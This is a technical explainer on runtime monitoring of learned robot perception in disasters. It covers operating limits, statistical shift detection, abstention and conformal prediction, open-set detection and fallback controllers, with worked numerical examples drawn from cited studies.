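Operating limits allow a monitor to ignore the image altogether. The German Aerospace Center tested this on a drone standing in for an air taxi, which must not land if there are people on the landing pad. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, set these limits for its person detector:

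- an altitude of 20 to 50 metres
- a speed of up to 10 metres a second
- a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical
- a position inside a set of virtual fences around the test airfield

The limits came from the available training data and engineering judgement. The monitor compared each measurement with its limit. For altitude, it subtracted the ground elevation on a terrain map from the satellite-navigation altitude, because a detector trained on people seen from 20 to 50 metres depends on height above the ground.

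The team made 12 flights in October 2022, with mannequins in place of people. On six of them, it deliberately broke a limit, for instance by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The flights produced 6,993 images. The team randomly selected 587 and labelled them by hand.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

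Precision is the share of reported people who were there, and recall is the share of people present that the detector found. Within the operating limits, the detector's miss rate fell from about 50% to 13%.

The size of this improvement depends partly on how often the team chose to break the limits. Torens and colleagues do not report what share of images the monitor rejected, so the loss of useful operation is unknown. The monitor did not find people in the rejected images. Rejecting an image removes a hazard only if the aircraft then does not land or a person checks the pad. In these tests, the monitor was not connected to the autopilot. The design gives the pilot a warning light, a count of recent images outside the limits and the live picture.

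In a separate test of image quality, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens for the last flight to blur the picture, and compared four simple measures of the images. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a substitute for contrast) were similar with and without tape. The share of pixels on an edge was at most 0.01 with tape and at least 0.1 without it. A fixed limit between these values would have separated all the blurred images from the clear ones, but the test covered only one fault over one airfield. Calm floodwater also has few edges, so the same limit might reject a clear view of a flooded field.

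EASA's definition of operating limits allows the limit on one quantity to depend on another. A drone's speed limit could therefore depend on how much ground each pixel covers, which affects motion blur. At 10 metres a second and an exposure of 1/500 of a second, a drone moves 2 centimetres while taking a picture. That is about a tenth of a pixel if each pixel covers 17.6 centimetres of ground, but more than a whole pixel if each covers 1.65 centimetres. A single speed limit would be too strict for the coarser camera or too loose for the finer one.

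Many disaster conditions can be written as limits of this kind, although most limits leave something out:

| Condition | What a robot can measure | What a limit may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse images | Centimetres of ground per pixel | Damage hidden beneath an intact roof |
| Darkness | Average image brightness | A deep shadow in a bright scene |
| Smoke | Edges or contrast in the image | A small plume hiding one person |
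| Extreme heat | Share of thermal pixels at the camera's maximum | A hot stump that looks like a person |
| Wind | Drift and tilt of the aircraft | A gust just ahead |

A limit on centimetres per pixel would have caught the shrunken images at Dekle Beach. The check compares the value in the image file with the limit in the approval document and needs no neural network.

Nobody can write a limit for "a kind of damage missing from the training data", because no instrument measures it. Even at the German airfield, the aircraft's written operating conditions included "good weather" without giving a number for it. The virtual fences were a substitute for measuring what the camera would see, and they worked because the team could assume a uniform concrete background everywhere inside them. A wildfire can change the ground inside the fence during a flight, so the drone's position no longer shows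 whether the scene will be familiar.

### Monitors tied to the robot's task

Another option is to measure how well the robot performs and ignore changes that do no harm. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) give each trial a penalty between 0 and 1. A robot arm that fails to lift a mug gets a penalty of 1. A drone's penalty rises as it passes closer to an obstacle, so near misses count as well as crashes.

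Their training method gives an upper bound on the robot's average cost in conditions like those it trained on. After n trials in a new place, the monitor raises an alarm if

average cost in the new trials − √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n) > upper bound from training

The square root accounts for chance variation in a small number of trials. If the upper bound has a probability δ of being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′.

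In the grasping experiment, the upper bound was 0.1 with δ = 0.01. Setting δ′ to 0.04 limits false alarms to 5%. After four trials, the allowance is 0.63, so three failures are just enough for an alarm, because 0.75 − 0.63 = 0.12, which exceeds 0.1. After 100 trials, the allowance is 0.13, and a failure rate of 23% is enough. The method can therefore detect a collapse in performance within a few trials, but needs many more to detect a moderate decline. When the robot arm switched from mugs to bowls, the monitor raised an alarm after four objects in simulation and three in reality.

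Farid and colleagues' monitor rarely flagged harmless changes. In one simulated test, the obstacles followed a different pattern from those in training, but the drone's expected performance was almost the same. The monitor flagged 0.1% of the test sets, compared with 100% for a monitor using the highest softmax probability and 98.6% for one using the highest raw class score.

In tests with a real drone, the monitor detected a fan's strongest wind, about 5 metres a second. The drone's control network received only depth images, which do not show wind, so a novelty score based on those images could not have detected it. When the team narrowed the gaps between the obstacles instead, ten flights were not enough to trigger an alarm at the 95% level. The monitor can also return "unknown". Its guarantee against misses limits how often it wrongly declares conditions no worse than in training, and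 does not cover "unknown" results.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- the trials are independent draws from the new conditions
- the robot can measure its cost after each trial
- engineers trained the control model with the method that produces the bound

All three are difficult in a disaster. Ten passes over one burning hillside are not ten independent trials, and a search drone cannot measure the cost of missing a casualty because it cannot detect the miss. The training bound requires at least eight environments, but with only eight, its margin alone exceeds 1, the highest possible cost, so no alarm could occur. The simulated drone had 10,000 environments for this step, whereas FLAME 3 covers six burns.

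The robot also has to incur the cost before the monitor can react. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs in future work. The earlier system by McAllister and colleagues already predicted collisions, though without a guarantee. It has an autoencoder, trained on familiar images, that turns a new image into several slightly different images resembling the training set. Collision predictors then estimate the time until a crash for each version, and the monitor raises an alarm if

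average time − β · (standard deviation of the times) < 2 seconds

If the rebuilt images show a black ceiling as white or grey, the predicted times hardly change. An unfamiliar traffic cone may appear as a different object each time, which makes the predicted times vary more. The monitor subtracts β times their standard deviation from their average, so a higher β makes it more cautious. With β = 2 and an average of 4 seconds, a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds gives 3 seconds and no alarm, while a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds gives 1 second and triggers an alarm.

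On the real car, the ensemble alone averted 89.6% of crashes at 50% autonomy and 65.2% at 90% autonomy. Rebuilding the images changed these figures to 91.4% and 64.0%, so most of the benefit came from predicting collisions with an ensemble.

The method assumes that the same underlying factors, such as the positions of walls and obstacles, explain both familiar and new scenes, and that the autoencoder can extract them from images it was not trained on. These assumptions hold better for a change of paint than for thick smoke. An autoencoder trained only in clear corridors might reconstruct smoke as open floor every time, and the predictions would then agree with one another even though they were wrong.

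### Vision-language models as early-warning monitors

A vision-language model can look at recent frames and judge whether a situation seems dangerous, without being trained for that particular robot. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision. The 34,912 test frames came from robots moving through indoor spaces and outdoor crowds, and none showed a disaster. Each model saw between 2 and 32 recent frames, in some tests with motion and distance readings as well, and chose between "safe", "potentially unsafe" and "unsafe". The correct answers were based mainly on the robot's distance from people and obstacles. In one dataset, anything closer than 0.6 metres was unsafe.

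The models almost never recognised an unsafe frame. Across all 96 combinations of model, input and number of frames, the highest recall for "unsafe" was 1.06%. Qwen reached 73.4% overall accuracy, but always answering "safe" would have scored 71.6%. In one of its most accurate settings, Qwen gave a warning label to 8.3% of safe frames and recognised 30.9% of potentially unsafe ones.

Farooq and colleagues argue that warning before an unsafe event matters more than recognising the event, partly because blur or a blocked view may make the final frames hard to read. They counted "potentially unsafe" as a warning. A warning was well timed if it left the robot enough time to react and brake, plus a safety margin, but no more than 5 seconds beyond that. The table shows two versions of InternVL that used only images.

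| Outcome for 86 unsafe events | 2 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Well timed | 19 | 18 |
| Too early | 49 | 51 |
| Too late | 11 | 15 |
| No warning | 7 | 2 |

The six-frame version gave some warning before 97.7% of the events, but a well-timed one before only 20.9%. An early warning can still be useful if the robot only slows down. The larger problem is false alarms. This version labelled 54.3% of all frames correctly, and 71.6% of the frames were safe. Even if all its correct labels were on safe frames, it must have given a warning label to at least 24% of the safe frames. A model that warns this often will give a warning before many accidents by chance.

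The models ran on recordings, and the timings depend on when the camera took each frame, so they do not measure how long a robot's own computer would take to answer. All three models have about 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the team did not train them for the task. Larger or specially trained models could do better.

A vision-language model may be more useful for problems that develop slowly. Sentinel compares successive plans to detect erratic movements, which need a quick response. It uses the vision-language model to check video of the whole task for a robot that has stalled or drifted away from its goal, where a delay matters less. Agia reports that the two methods together detected over 97% of unknown failures in simulated and real manipulation tasks. That figure counts a warning at any point in a failed run. Agia measures false alarms in successful runs and the time to detection separately.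 A drone circling the same burned hillside because it no longer recognises its landmarks would be a similar failure outdoors, but the manipulation tests do not show whether the model could detect it through smoke.

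## When the classifier should decline to answer

A monitor usually raises an alarm about a robot's perception in general. A classifier can also refuse to label a particular image and leave the decision to another component or a person, which is called **abstention**. The classifier needs a rule for when refusing is better than answering, because refusing too often makes the robot useless and refusing too rarely lets errors through.

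### Chow's rule

The standard rule comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a decision problem in which errors, refusals and correct readings each have their own loss. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow's 1957 paper already derived the best possible rule. People usually cite Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which relates a system's error rate to its refusal rate.

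Let ℓ(y, a) be the cost of giving label a when the correct label is y. The expected cost of giving label a to image x is then

r(a | x) = Σ p(y | x) · ℓ(y, a)

where the sum covers all possible labels y. Let c be the cost of asking a person. The choice made for one image does not change the cost of any other, so a system that takes the cheapest option for every image also has the lowest average cost. It should therefore find the label with the smallest expected cost, give that label if the cost is below c, and ask if it is above c. When every error costs 1, the expected cost is simply the chance of being wrong, and the system asks whenever its highest probability is below 1 − c.

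Suppose an aircraft is about to drop water on a hillside, and a drone must classify the ground as clear of people or occupied. A wrong "clear" carries a loss of 1,000 units, a wrong "occupied", which cancels the drop needlessly, carries a loss of 50, and asking instead of answering carries a loss of 10. If p is the probability that someone is there, answering "clear" has an expected loss of 1,000p and answering "occupied" has an expected loss of 50(1 − p).

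| Chance of a person | Say "clear" | Say "occupied" | Ask | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 49.75 | 10 | Say "clear" |
| 2% | 20 | 49 | 10 | Ask |
| 90% | 900 | 5 | 10 | Say "occupied" |

Asking has the lowest expected loss when p, the probability that a person is present, is between 1% and 80%. A drone that could not ask would have to switch from "clear" to "occupied" at about 4.8%, so it would approve the drop at a 2% chance that someone is there.

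The range of probabilities in which the drone should ask depends on the cost of asking. If a delay raises that cost from 10 to 40, asking is worthwhile only between 4% and 20%, and above a cost of about 47.6 it is never worthwhile. The rule also assumes that the cost of asking is the same for every image, which is doubtful when the operator is looking at the same smoky picture. If the operator misses one person in ten, the expected cost of asking is 10 + 100p, even ignoring the operator's false alarms. Asking then has the lowest expected cost only when p is between about 1.1% and 27%. Above that range, the drone should treat the ground as occupied without asking.

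### When the probability is wrong

Chow's rule takes the probability p as given, so a bad estimate of p can lead to a bad answer even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose the drone meets a kind of smoke missing from its training data and reports a 0.5% chance of a person, although people are present in 20% of such scenes. Under the rule, it answers "clear" because the expected loss appears to be only 5. The actual expected loss is 200, compared with 40 for "occupied" and 10 for asking.

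A classifier has good **calibration** if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Among all the images it gives a 0.5% chance of containing a person, about 1 in 200 should contain one. Engineers can check this on familiar images, but the result may not hold for unfamiliar ones, because the classifier's probability applies only if the image is familiar.

If u is the chance that the image is unfamiliar, the overall chance of a person in this example is

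(1 − u) · 0.005 + u · 0.20

This exceeds 1% once u, the chance that the image is unfamiliar, is above about 2.6%, so the drone should ask even when that chance is small. This rule is hard to apply directly because a novelty score is not a probability and nobody knows the 20% in advance.

Pohland and Tomlin's system multiplies the classifier's probability by an estimate of how likely the image is to be familiar, based on how well an autoencoder rebuilds it. The AUROC for separating correctly classified images from unfamiliar ones was 0.99 for the moon scenes, compared with 0.76 for the softmax alone, and 0.98 for the park, compared with 0.69. For the speed limit signs, both methods scored 0.94. Pohland and Tomlin ran these tests themselves, on three small problems.

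Better calibration on familiar images can make a classifier's confidence less useful for detecting unfamiliar ones. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the class scores by a constant chosen to make the confidences match the observed accuracy. On Pohland and Tomlin's park images, it raised the AUROC for separating correct answers from ordinary mistakes from 0.67 to 0.87, but lowered the AUROC for separating them from the unfamiliar pavilion from 0.69 to 0.56. It changed almost nothing on the other two sets of images.

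Long before modern neural networks, researchers recognised that errors in a classifier's probabilities make it harder to decide when it should decline to answer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says the exact probabilities cannot be known in practice, and proposes limiting how often the classifier may refuse instead of relying on them and on known error costs. Both approaches still depend on existing data, and a fire unlike any in those data may produce different errors.

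### Error against coverage

The costs are hard to set as well. The figures in the water-drop example make one drop on a person equal to 20 needless cancellations, and few agencies would want to write that down. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that errors and refusals may not even be measured in the same units. **Selective classification** avoids the comparison by reporting two numbers:

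coverage = images answered / all images

selective error = wrong answers / images answered

An agency can then set a maximum selective error and ask for the highest coverage. If its operators can review only a fifth of the images, it can instead require 80% coverage and ask for the lowest error. Franc and colleagues proved that both versions lead to the same strategy as Chow's rule, which is to rank images by expected loss and decline to classify those above a threshold. The classifier therefore needs only a score that ranks the images correctly, and the agency can use labelled images to set the threshold.

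Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors on 1,000 images. The table shows what happens if it declines to classify the 200 images with the lowest confidence, depending on how well confidence tracks accuracy.

| Ranking | Errors among the 200 refused | Selective error |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 | 1.25% |
| No better than chance | 10 | 5% |
| Misleading | 2 | 6% |

Coverage is 80% in all three rows. The risk–coverage curve plots selective error at every coverage and should fall as the classifier refuses more images. If confidence is misleading, the curve rises instead. Shah's apple-leaf network tended to be more confident about flowers than about leaves, so it would tend to refuse the leaves first.

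A curve measured over a whole season can also hide what happens on a single flight. Coverage of 80% could mean that the classifier answers every frame on four clear flights and none on a fifth flight through smoke. An overconfident classifier is more dangerous, because it may keep answering 80% of the frames in smoke while far more of its answers are wrong. Coverage is easy to monitor in flight, but selective error is hard to monitor because the images aren't labeled.

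### Conformal prediction

**Conformal prediction** replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as needing no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the usual procedure, here with 500 images and an allowed error rate α of 10%:

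1. Engineers set aside 500 labelled images that the classifier has never seen.
2. For each image, they compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means the classifier was badly wrong.
3. They sort the scores and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With n = 500, this is the 451st lowest.
4. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score would be no higher than that value.

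If the 451st score is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. An image with probabilities of 0.60 for person, 0.30 for vehicle and 0.10 for background gets the set {person, vehicle}. A drone could act when the set contains exactly one label and ask for help otherwise.

The guarantee relies on **exchangeability**, which means that every ordering of the 500 calibration images and the new one is equally likely. Independent images from the same distribution satisfy it. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%. In general, ignoring ties between scores,

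1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

This holds even for a terrible classifier, whose sets would simply be too large to be useful.

The guarantee holds only on average over all images. If a fifth of the images are smoky, the sets could contain the correct label for 98% of clear images but only 58% of smoky ones and still meet it. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this simple version tends to perform too well on easy groups and too badly on hard ones, and they describe a variant designed to reduce the gap.

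It also doesn't limit the error rate among the images the drone answers. Out of 1,000 images, about 100 sets may lack the correct label. If 500 images get a single-label set and all 100 errors are among them, 20% of the drone's answers are wrong.

In a new disaster, exchangeability fails. If smoke pushes the scores up so that 40% of them exceed 0.85, the sets contain the correct label only 60% of the time, and the procedure does not detect this. If an object belongs to a new class, no set can contain the correct label because it is not on the list. Sinha and colleagues warn that confidence measures, including conformal ones, are hard to keep calibrated under distribution shift. Corrections exist for covariate shift, but they require engineers to know how much more common each kind of image has become, which a team on its first flight cannot know.

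Counting frames as independent observations overstates the evidence. If an agency takes one image from each past fire, it needs at least nine fires for a 90% guarantee on a new fire, because with fewer the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 fires. The six burns in FLAME 3 would support a guarantee of at most 6/7, or about 86%, and only for another burn of the same kind.

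### Conformal thresholds on real robots

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested such thresholds on robot arms under changing conditions. Control models turned camera images and a written instruction into the arms' movements. These models stayed fixed, and a small network used each model's internal values at every step to produce a risk score for the whole task.

The SAFE method uses conformal prediction on the robot's successful runs to set an alarm threshold for each step. The parameter α is roughly the share of successful runs allowed to set off an alarm. Even when its assumptions hold, the method therefore limits false alarms but not the number of failures it misses.

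The team then tested a real robot arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions. The table gives F1 scores for two control models, π₀ and π₀-FAST, averaged over values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. F1 combines the share of failures detected and the share of alarms that were right.

| Failure detector | π₀ | π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |
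| SAFE, using ordinary runs | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Altered runs added to calibration only | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Altered runs added to training only | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| SAFECAST, altered runs added to both | 0.54 | 0.81 |

With either control model, SAFE scored worse on average than an alarm that goes off on every run. Such an alarm is useless in practice and scores well here because more than half of the runs failed, but the comparison shows that the thresholds were unreliable. With π₀ and α = 0.1, SAFE's F1 was 0.17. If at least half of its alarms were right, it detected roughly one failure in ten.

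For the altered runs, the researchers added distracting objects or reworded the instructions and had the robot try again. For π₀, using these runs in calibration barely helped, because moving a threshold cannot do much when the score does not separate successes from failures. Using them in training helped much more. Still, no detector for π₀ matched the constant alarm at any value of α.

These scores all come from changed conditions, so they do not show how much the changes contributed to the weakness. Calibration data were also scarce, with only 14 successful ordinary runs for π₀. In simulation, where there were more runs, SAFE scored 0.71 with π₀, compared with 0.53 for a constant alarm.

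When Rajaprakash and colleagues also varied the lighting, table texture and grammar in the simulated runs, the detectors generally did worse than with distracting objects and simple rewording alone. The team states that SAFECAST does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary shifts and may still fail on changes that its altered runs did not include. A fire agency could likewise add artificial haze to its calibration images, but this would not guarantee reliable performance on burning peat.

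### Detecting new classes with a guarantee

Abstention based on class probabilities suits images that fall between known classes. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) note in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* that it can fail on a new class, because an overconfident classifier will not abstain.

**Open-set recognition** lets a classifier answer "none of the known classes". Hodge and colleagues treat it as a branch of out-of-distribution detection. A central idea is "open space", the region of possible feature values outside the training data, where a classifier should not assign a known label. A well-known method, OpenMax, lowers the scores of the known classes when an image lies far from their typical examples and gives the difference to an "unknown" class. In Pohland and Tomlin's tests, OpenMax separated correctly classified images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.75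 for the park, but did no better than guessing for the moon scenes (0.50) and the speed limit signs (0.48).

Liu and colleagues found a way to guarantee how many new objects a system detects. Familiar images alone are not enough for such a guarantee, so their method uses two collections: a clean one with only known classes, and an unlabelled mixture in which a share u of the images are new. The method works with any novelty score that tends to be higher for new images than for familiar ones.

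Let F(s) be the share of images that score at or below s. The mixture is made up of familiar and new images, so

F_mixed(s) = (1 − u) · F_clean(s) + u · F_new(s)

Rearranging this gives the unknown part:

F_new(s) = [F_mixed(s) − (1 − u) · F_clean(s)] / u

Suppose new objects make up 10% of the mixture (u = 0.1), and 90% of the clean images and 81.5% of the mixture score at or below some threshold. Then F_new, the share of new objects that score at or below it, is (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.90) / 0.1, or 5%. The threshold would catch 95% of the new objects and raise a false alarm on 10% of familiar images. This calculation requires no labelled new objects.

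Dividing by u magnifies any sampling error, so the method needs a lot of data. To catch all but a share q + ε of the new objects with probability 1 − δ, each collection must contain more than

n = ½ · ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] · (1/ε)² · ((2 − u)/u)²

images, where q is the target miss rate and ε allows for sampling error. With q, ε and δ all at 5%, the guarantee is to detect 90% of new objects. It requires about 7,900 images in each collection if half the mixture is new, 315,000 if a tenth is new, and 35 million if a hundredth is new.

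In Liu and colleagues' experiments, collections smaller than the formula requires often worked. In a test on artificial data with a target of 98% and u at 1%, the system detected 71% of new objects with 100 examples per collection and 93.2% with 10,000.

Engineers must also know u, the share of images that show new objects, or at least an upper bound on it, and the paper offers no method that guarantees one. People could estimate u by checking a random sample by hand. If they find 5 new objects in 200 independent images, the estimate is 2.5%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about 5%. Using a bound above the true u increases false alarms. On six standard datasets, false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% when the system knew u exactly, and overestimating u by at most one percentage point increased them by 1 to 33.6 percentage points.

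The strongest assumption is that future new objects come from the same source as those in the mixture, though they can make up a different share of the total. If a team used images from the first flight over a flood to set a threshold for the second, the guarantee would cover the kinds of debris that the first flight recorded, but not a chemical tank that broke loose overnight.

### Partial answers

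A classifier that cannot reliably identify an object may still provide useful information about it. Suppose the probabilities are 0.40 for a person, 0.35 for a fire engine, 0.20 for a glowing stump and 0.05 for cool ground. No single label is reliable, but the first three add up to a 0.95 probability of "hot object". A conformal set such as {person, vehicle} is another useful partial answer.

On unfamiliar input, the sum can be as wrong as the probabilities in it. "Hot object, kind unknown" is safer when "hot" comes directly from a thermal camera's temperature reading and only the kind depends on the classifier. The reading can still be wrong if, for example, smoke or flames lie between the camera and the object, but it doesn't depend on whether the object was in the training data. That label may be enough reason to delay the water drop until someone has looked.

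A classifier can also give a partial answer by classifying only part of an image. Pohland and Tomlin's system divides an image into regions, hides each one and has another network fill it in from the surroundings. A region that the network fills in badly is probably unfamiliar, so the system gives it a low reliability score. A drone could use these scores to report that it has searched the left half of a hillside but not the right half, which is under smoke. The tests did not include disasters, so it is unknown how well the scores would work in smoke.

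### Why a refusal must not become "nothing found"

A search map needs at least three values for each patch of ground: "person found", "searched, nothing found" and "unchecked". Suppose a patch has a 10% chance of containing a casualty, and the detector finds 90% of the people it looks for when it is working properly. If it searches the patch and finds nobody, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1.1%

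ignoring false detections. If the detector refuses to answer, it has not searched the patch, and the chance should stay near 10%. Recording the refusal as "nothing found" makes the patch look nine times safer than it is. If the detector refuses 20 such patches, they contain two casualties on average, while the map implies about 0.2. A planner that sends teams to the most promising ground would leave those patches until last.

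Refusals are also unlikely to be random. People partly covered by ash or debris are harder to recognise than bare ground, so a detector might refuse 30% of patches with a casualty and 10% of those without. If the estimated chance of a casualty in a patch was 10%, a refusal should raise it to 25%. Treating the refusal as an empty result would lower the estimate instead.

Software can easily mistake a refusal for clear ground. An empty list of boxes can mean that the ground is clear, that the detector refused the image, or that the frame never reached the network. A program that only counts boxes records zero in all three cases. Performance records can also hide the problem. Selective error is measured only on the images a detector accepts, so a detector that refuses every difficult scene appears very accurate. If engineers later train a model on records that list refused smoky images as empty,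 the model learns to treat smoke as a sign that nobody is there.

At Dekle Beach, the hurricane team withheld the labels it considered invalid instead of marking the buildings undamaged. A robot can do the same by marking every patch "unchecked" at the start and changing it to "searched, nothing found" only after the detector has processed a usable image and given a valid answer. A crash, a lost frame or a refusal then leaves the patch unchecked. Commanders can use the resulting map to decide where to send another drone or a search team, though they may dislike seeing large unchecked areas.

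## What the robot does after an alarm

A patch of ground can stay "unchecked" on a search map for as long as a person needs to decide about it, but a moving robot has no such neutral state. Stopping leaves a ground vehicle wherever it happens to be, hovering uses up a drone's battery, and landing puts the drone on whatever is below. Sinha and colleagues, in their overview of unfamiliar data in robotics, give the example of a delivery drone that has to land when its object detector becomes unreliable, and could come down on a busy road.

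A **fallback** is a prepared action that a robot takes when it can no longer rely on its normal perception or plan. A fallback may itself need things such as clear ground or a working position sensor, and the robot has to make sure these are available before the alarm, because there may be no time afterwards.

### Stopping distance

The simplest fallback is to brake. A robot moving at speed v, with a delay τ between the hazard and the start of braking, and a deceleration a, needs a distance of

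d = vτ + v² / (2a)

A drone flying at 10 metres a second and braking at 4 m/s² travels 12.5 metres before it stops. A half-second delay before braking raises the total to 17.5 metres. A two-second delay raises it to 32.5 metres, 20 of which the drone covers before it begins to slow down.

The formula also gives a speed limit for flying in smoke. A drone that can detect obstacles only 20 metres ahead can fly at up to 10.8 metres a second with a half-second delay, but only 7.0 metres a second with a two-second delay. These limits leave no margin for a tailwind or a heavy payload.

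### Fallback actions near a moving fire

Braking only gains time. Hodge and colleagues describe an alert strategy that developers prepare as part of deployment. It defines the immediate action, how to judge the alert's effect, and how to correct the cause. The table compares six immediate actions for a drone and a ground vehicle near a moving fire front. The comparison is based on reasoning about what each action requires, and field trials might change the details.

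| Action | What it needs | When it endangers a drone | When it endangers a ground vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Room ahead and a reliable speed reading | It spends longer in hot, turbulent air | It spends longer in the path of the fire |
| Hold position | A position estimate that does not depend on the failed camera | The battery runs low, or firefighting aircraft need the airspace | The front reaches it, or it blocks a crew's escape route |
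| Retreat along the known path | A stored route and evidence that it is still open | Smoke or another aircraft has moved into the route | Fire or a fallen tree has closed the track |
| Change sensor | A sensor that works in the present conditions | A thermal camera sees through smoke but misses a thin cable | Radar detects a tree trunk but misses a hole under the ash |
| Land or park | Clear, unburned ground that will stay clear | People, traffic or dry grass are below | The parking place lies in the path of the fire |
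| Hand over to a person | A radio link, a usable picture and someone with time to look | The link fails while the drone waits | The answer comes after the way out has closed |

Holding position can be risky even when it looks cautious, because hovering uses battery the drone may need to fly home. Suppose a drone has 10 minutes of battery left and needs 4 to fly home at 10 metres a second. If it keeps 2 minutes in reserve, it can hover for 4. A headwind of 5 metres a second would halve its ground speed and double the flight home to 8 minutes, leaving no time to hover. The drone therefore needs a wind estimate to calculate whether it has time to wait.

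Waiting can also remove other options. Suppose a ground vehicle has driven 600 metres up a forest track and can return at 2 metres a second, which takes 5 minutes. A fire front 200 metres from the entrance is advancing at half a metre a second, so it will reach the entrance in 6 minutes and 40 seconds. The vehicle can wait at most 100 seconds before starting back. If it holds for two minutes while an operator studies the picture, it will reach the entrance 20 seconds after the fire.

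A stopped vehicle can also be a hazard to others, as when driverless taxis stopped in the streets during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025. On a single-lane fire road, a stopped robot could trap the fire engine behind it.

Slowing down is often a sensible first response because it gives the robot more time to choose among the other actions. But it is wrong for a drone in a column of hot rising air or a vehicle with fire close behind. The robot therefore needs to estimate where the fire is heading using something other than the detector that set off the alarm.

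### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers faced a version of this problem before neural networks became common, because complex control software can perform better than simple software but is harder to verify. The **Simplex architecture**, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), uses both. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a switch transfers control to a simple, well-understood one before the system reaches a state it could not recover from. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose flight software combines a sophisticated normal controller with a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

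The system must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still succeed. If the simple controller only brakes, a drone's stopping distance determines when to switch. Suppose the drone flies at 10 metres a second, needs half a second to switch controllers, and checks its distance from obstacles every tenth of a second. It must switch when an obstacle is 18.5 metres away, which is the 17.5 metres it needs to stop plus the 1 metre it might cover before the next check. As long as the measurements are right and the brakes work, no error by the complex controller can cause a collision with that obstacle.

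Aviation engineers call this kind of protection **runtime assurance**. ASTM International published a standard for it, F3269, for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. The standard describes a complex function surrounded by a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Developers then need to show that these simpler parts keep the aircraft within safe limits, rather than verify every behaviour of the complex function.

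The F-16 fighter has a well-known system of this kind, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map to avoid hitting the ground. If the pilot does not pull up in time, the system automatically rolls the wings level and climbs. It does this regardless of why the pilot failed to react, but it depends on the map and on the aircraft's position.

That dependence is a serious problem for a robot that measures its surroundings with a learned detector. If the detector misses a tree, the measured distance to the nearest obstacle stays large, and the system never switches to the simple controller, even though that controller is available.

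### Keeping a recovery set within reach

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) combine a perception alarm with a fallback that does not use the learned perception. In model predictive control (MPC), a robot plans a short stretch of movement, carries out only the first step, and then plans again.

The robot's learned perception system estimates its full state x, including position, but may fail without warning. Basic sensors provide a more limited measurement y, such as speed and tilt. The method assumes this measurement is always accurate.

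A **recovery set** is a group of states in which the robot can stay safe using y alone. If R is the set, u(y) is the recovery command and w is a disturbance such as wind, then the next state f must satisfy

f(x, u(y), w) is in R, for every x in R and every allowed w

After an alarm, a drone that has landed in an empty field and turned off its motors no longer needs a detector to avoid trees, because it isn't moving. A drone hovering among trees would still depend on its camera if nothing else could measure its drift.

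At every step, the controller computes two plans. The normal plan heads for the goal, and the fallback plan uses only the basic sensors to reach a recovery set within a fixed number of steps. Both plans must begin with the same command, so that after carrying it out, the robot can still follow the rest of the fallback plan if an alarm occurs at the next step. The robot cannot take a route for which no such pair of plans exists, even if that route is shorter.

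The fallback plan has to allow for normal errors in perception. Engineers choose a limit on these errors, such as 10 centimetres in position, and the controller checks that the plan works for any error within that limit. A larger limit makes the robot keep further from obstacles throughout the mission, while a smaller one triggers the fallback more often.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot stays within its safety limits if several conditions hold:

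- the basic measurements remain accurate throughout
- wind and other disturbances stay within known bounds
- a workable fallback plan exists at the start
- the monitor raises its alarm no later than the first perception error that exceeds the limit

The last condition requires a good threshold, which the team sets with a form of conformal prediction. Each recorded run in which perception fails supplies one novelty score, from the moment of the first failure. If m runs contain a failure, the probability of missing a failure on a new run is at most

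δ + 1/(m + 1) + shift

where δ is the chosen risk and "shift" measures how much failures in use differ from the recorded ones. Suppose 19 runs contained failures and δ is 10%. Ignoring ties, the monitor then raises an alarm if the current score reaches the second-lowest of the 19, and on average it misses 2 in 20 new failures from the same conditions.

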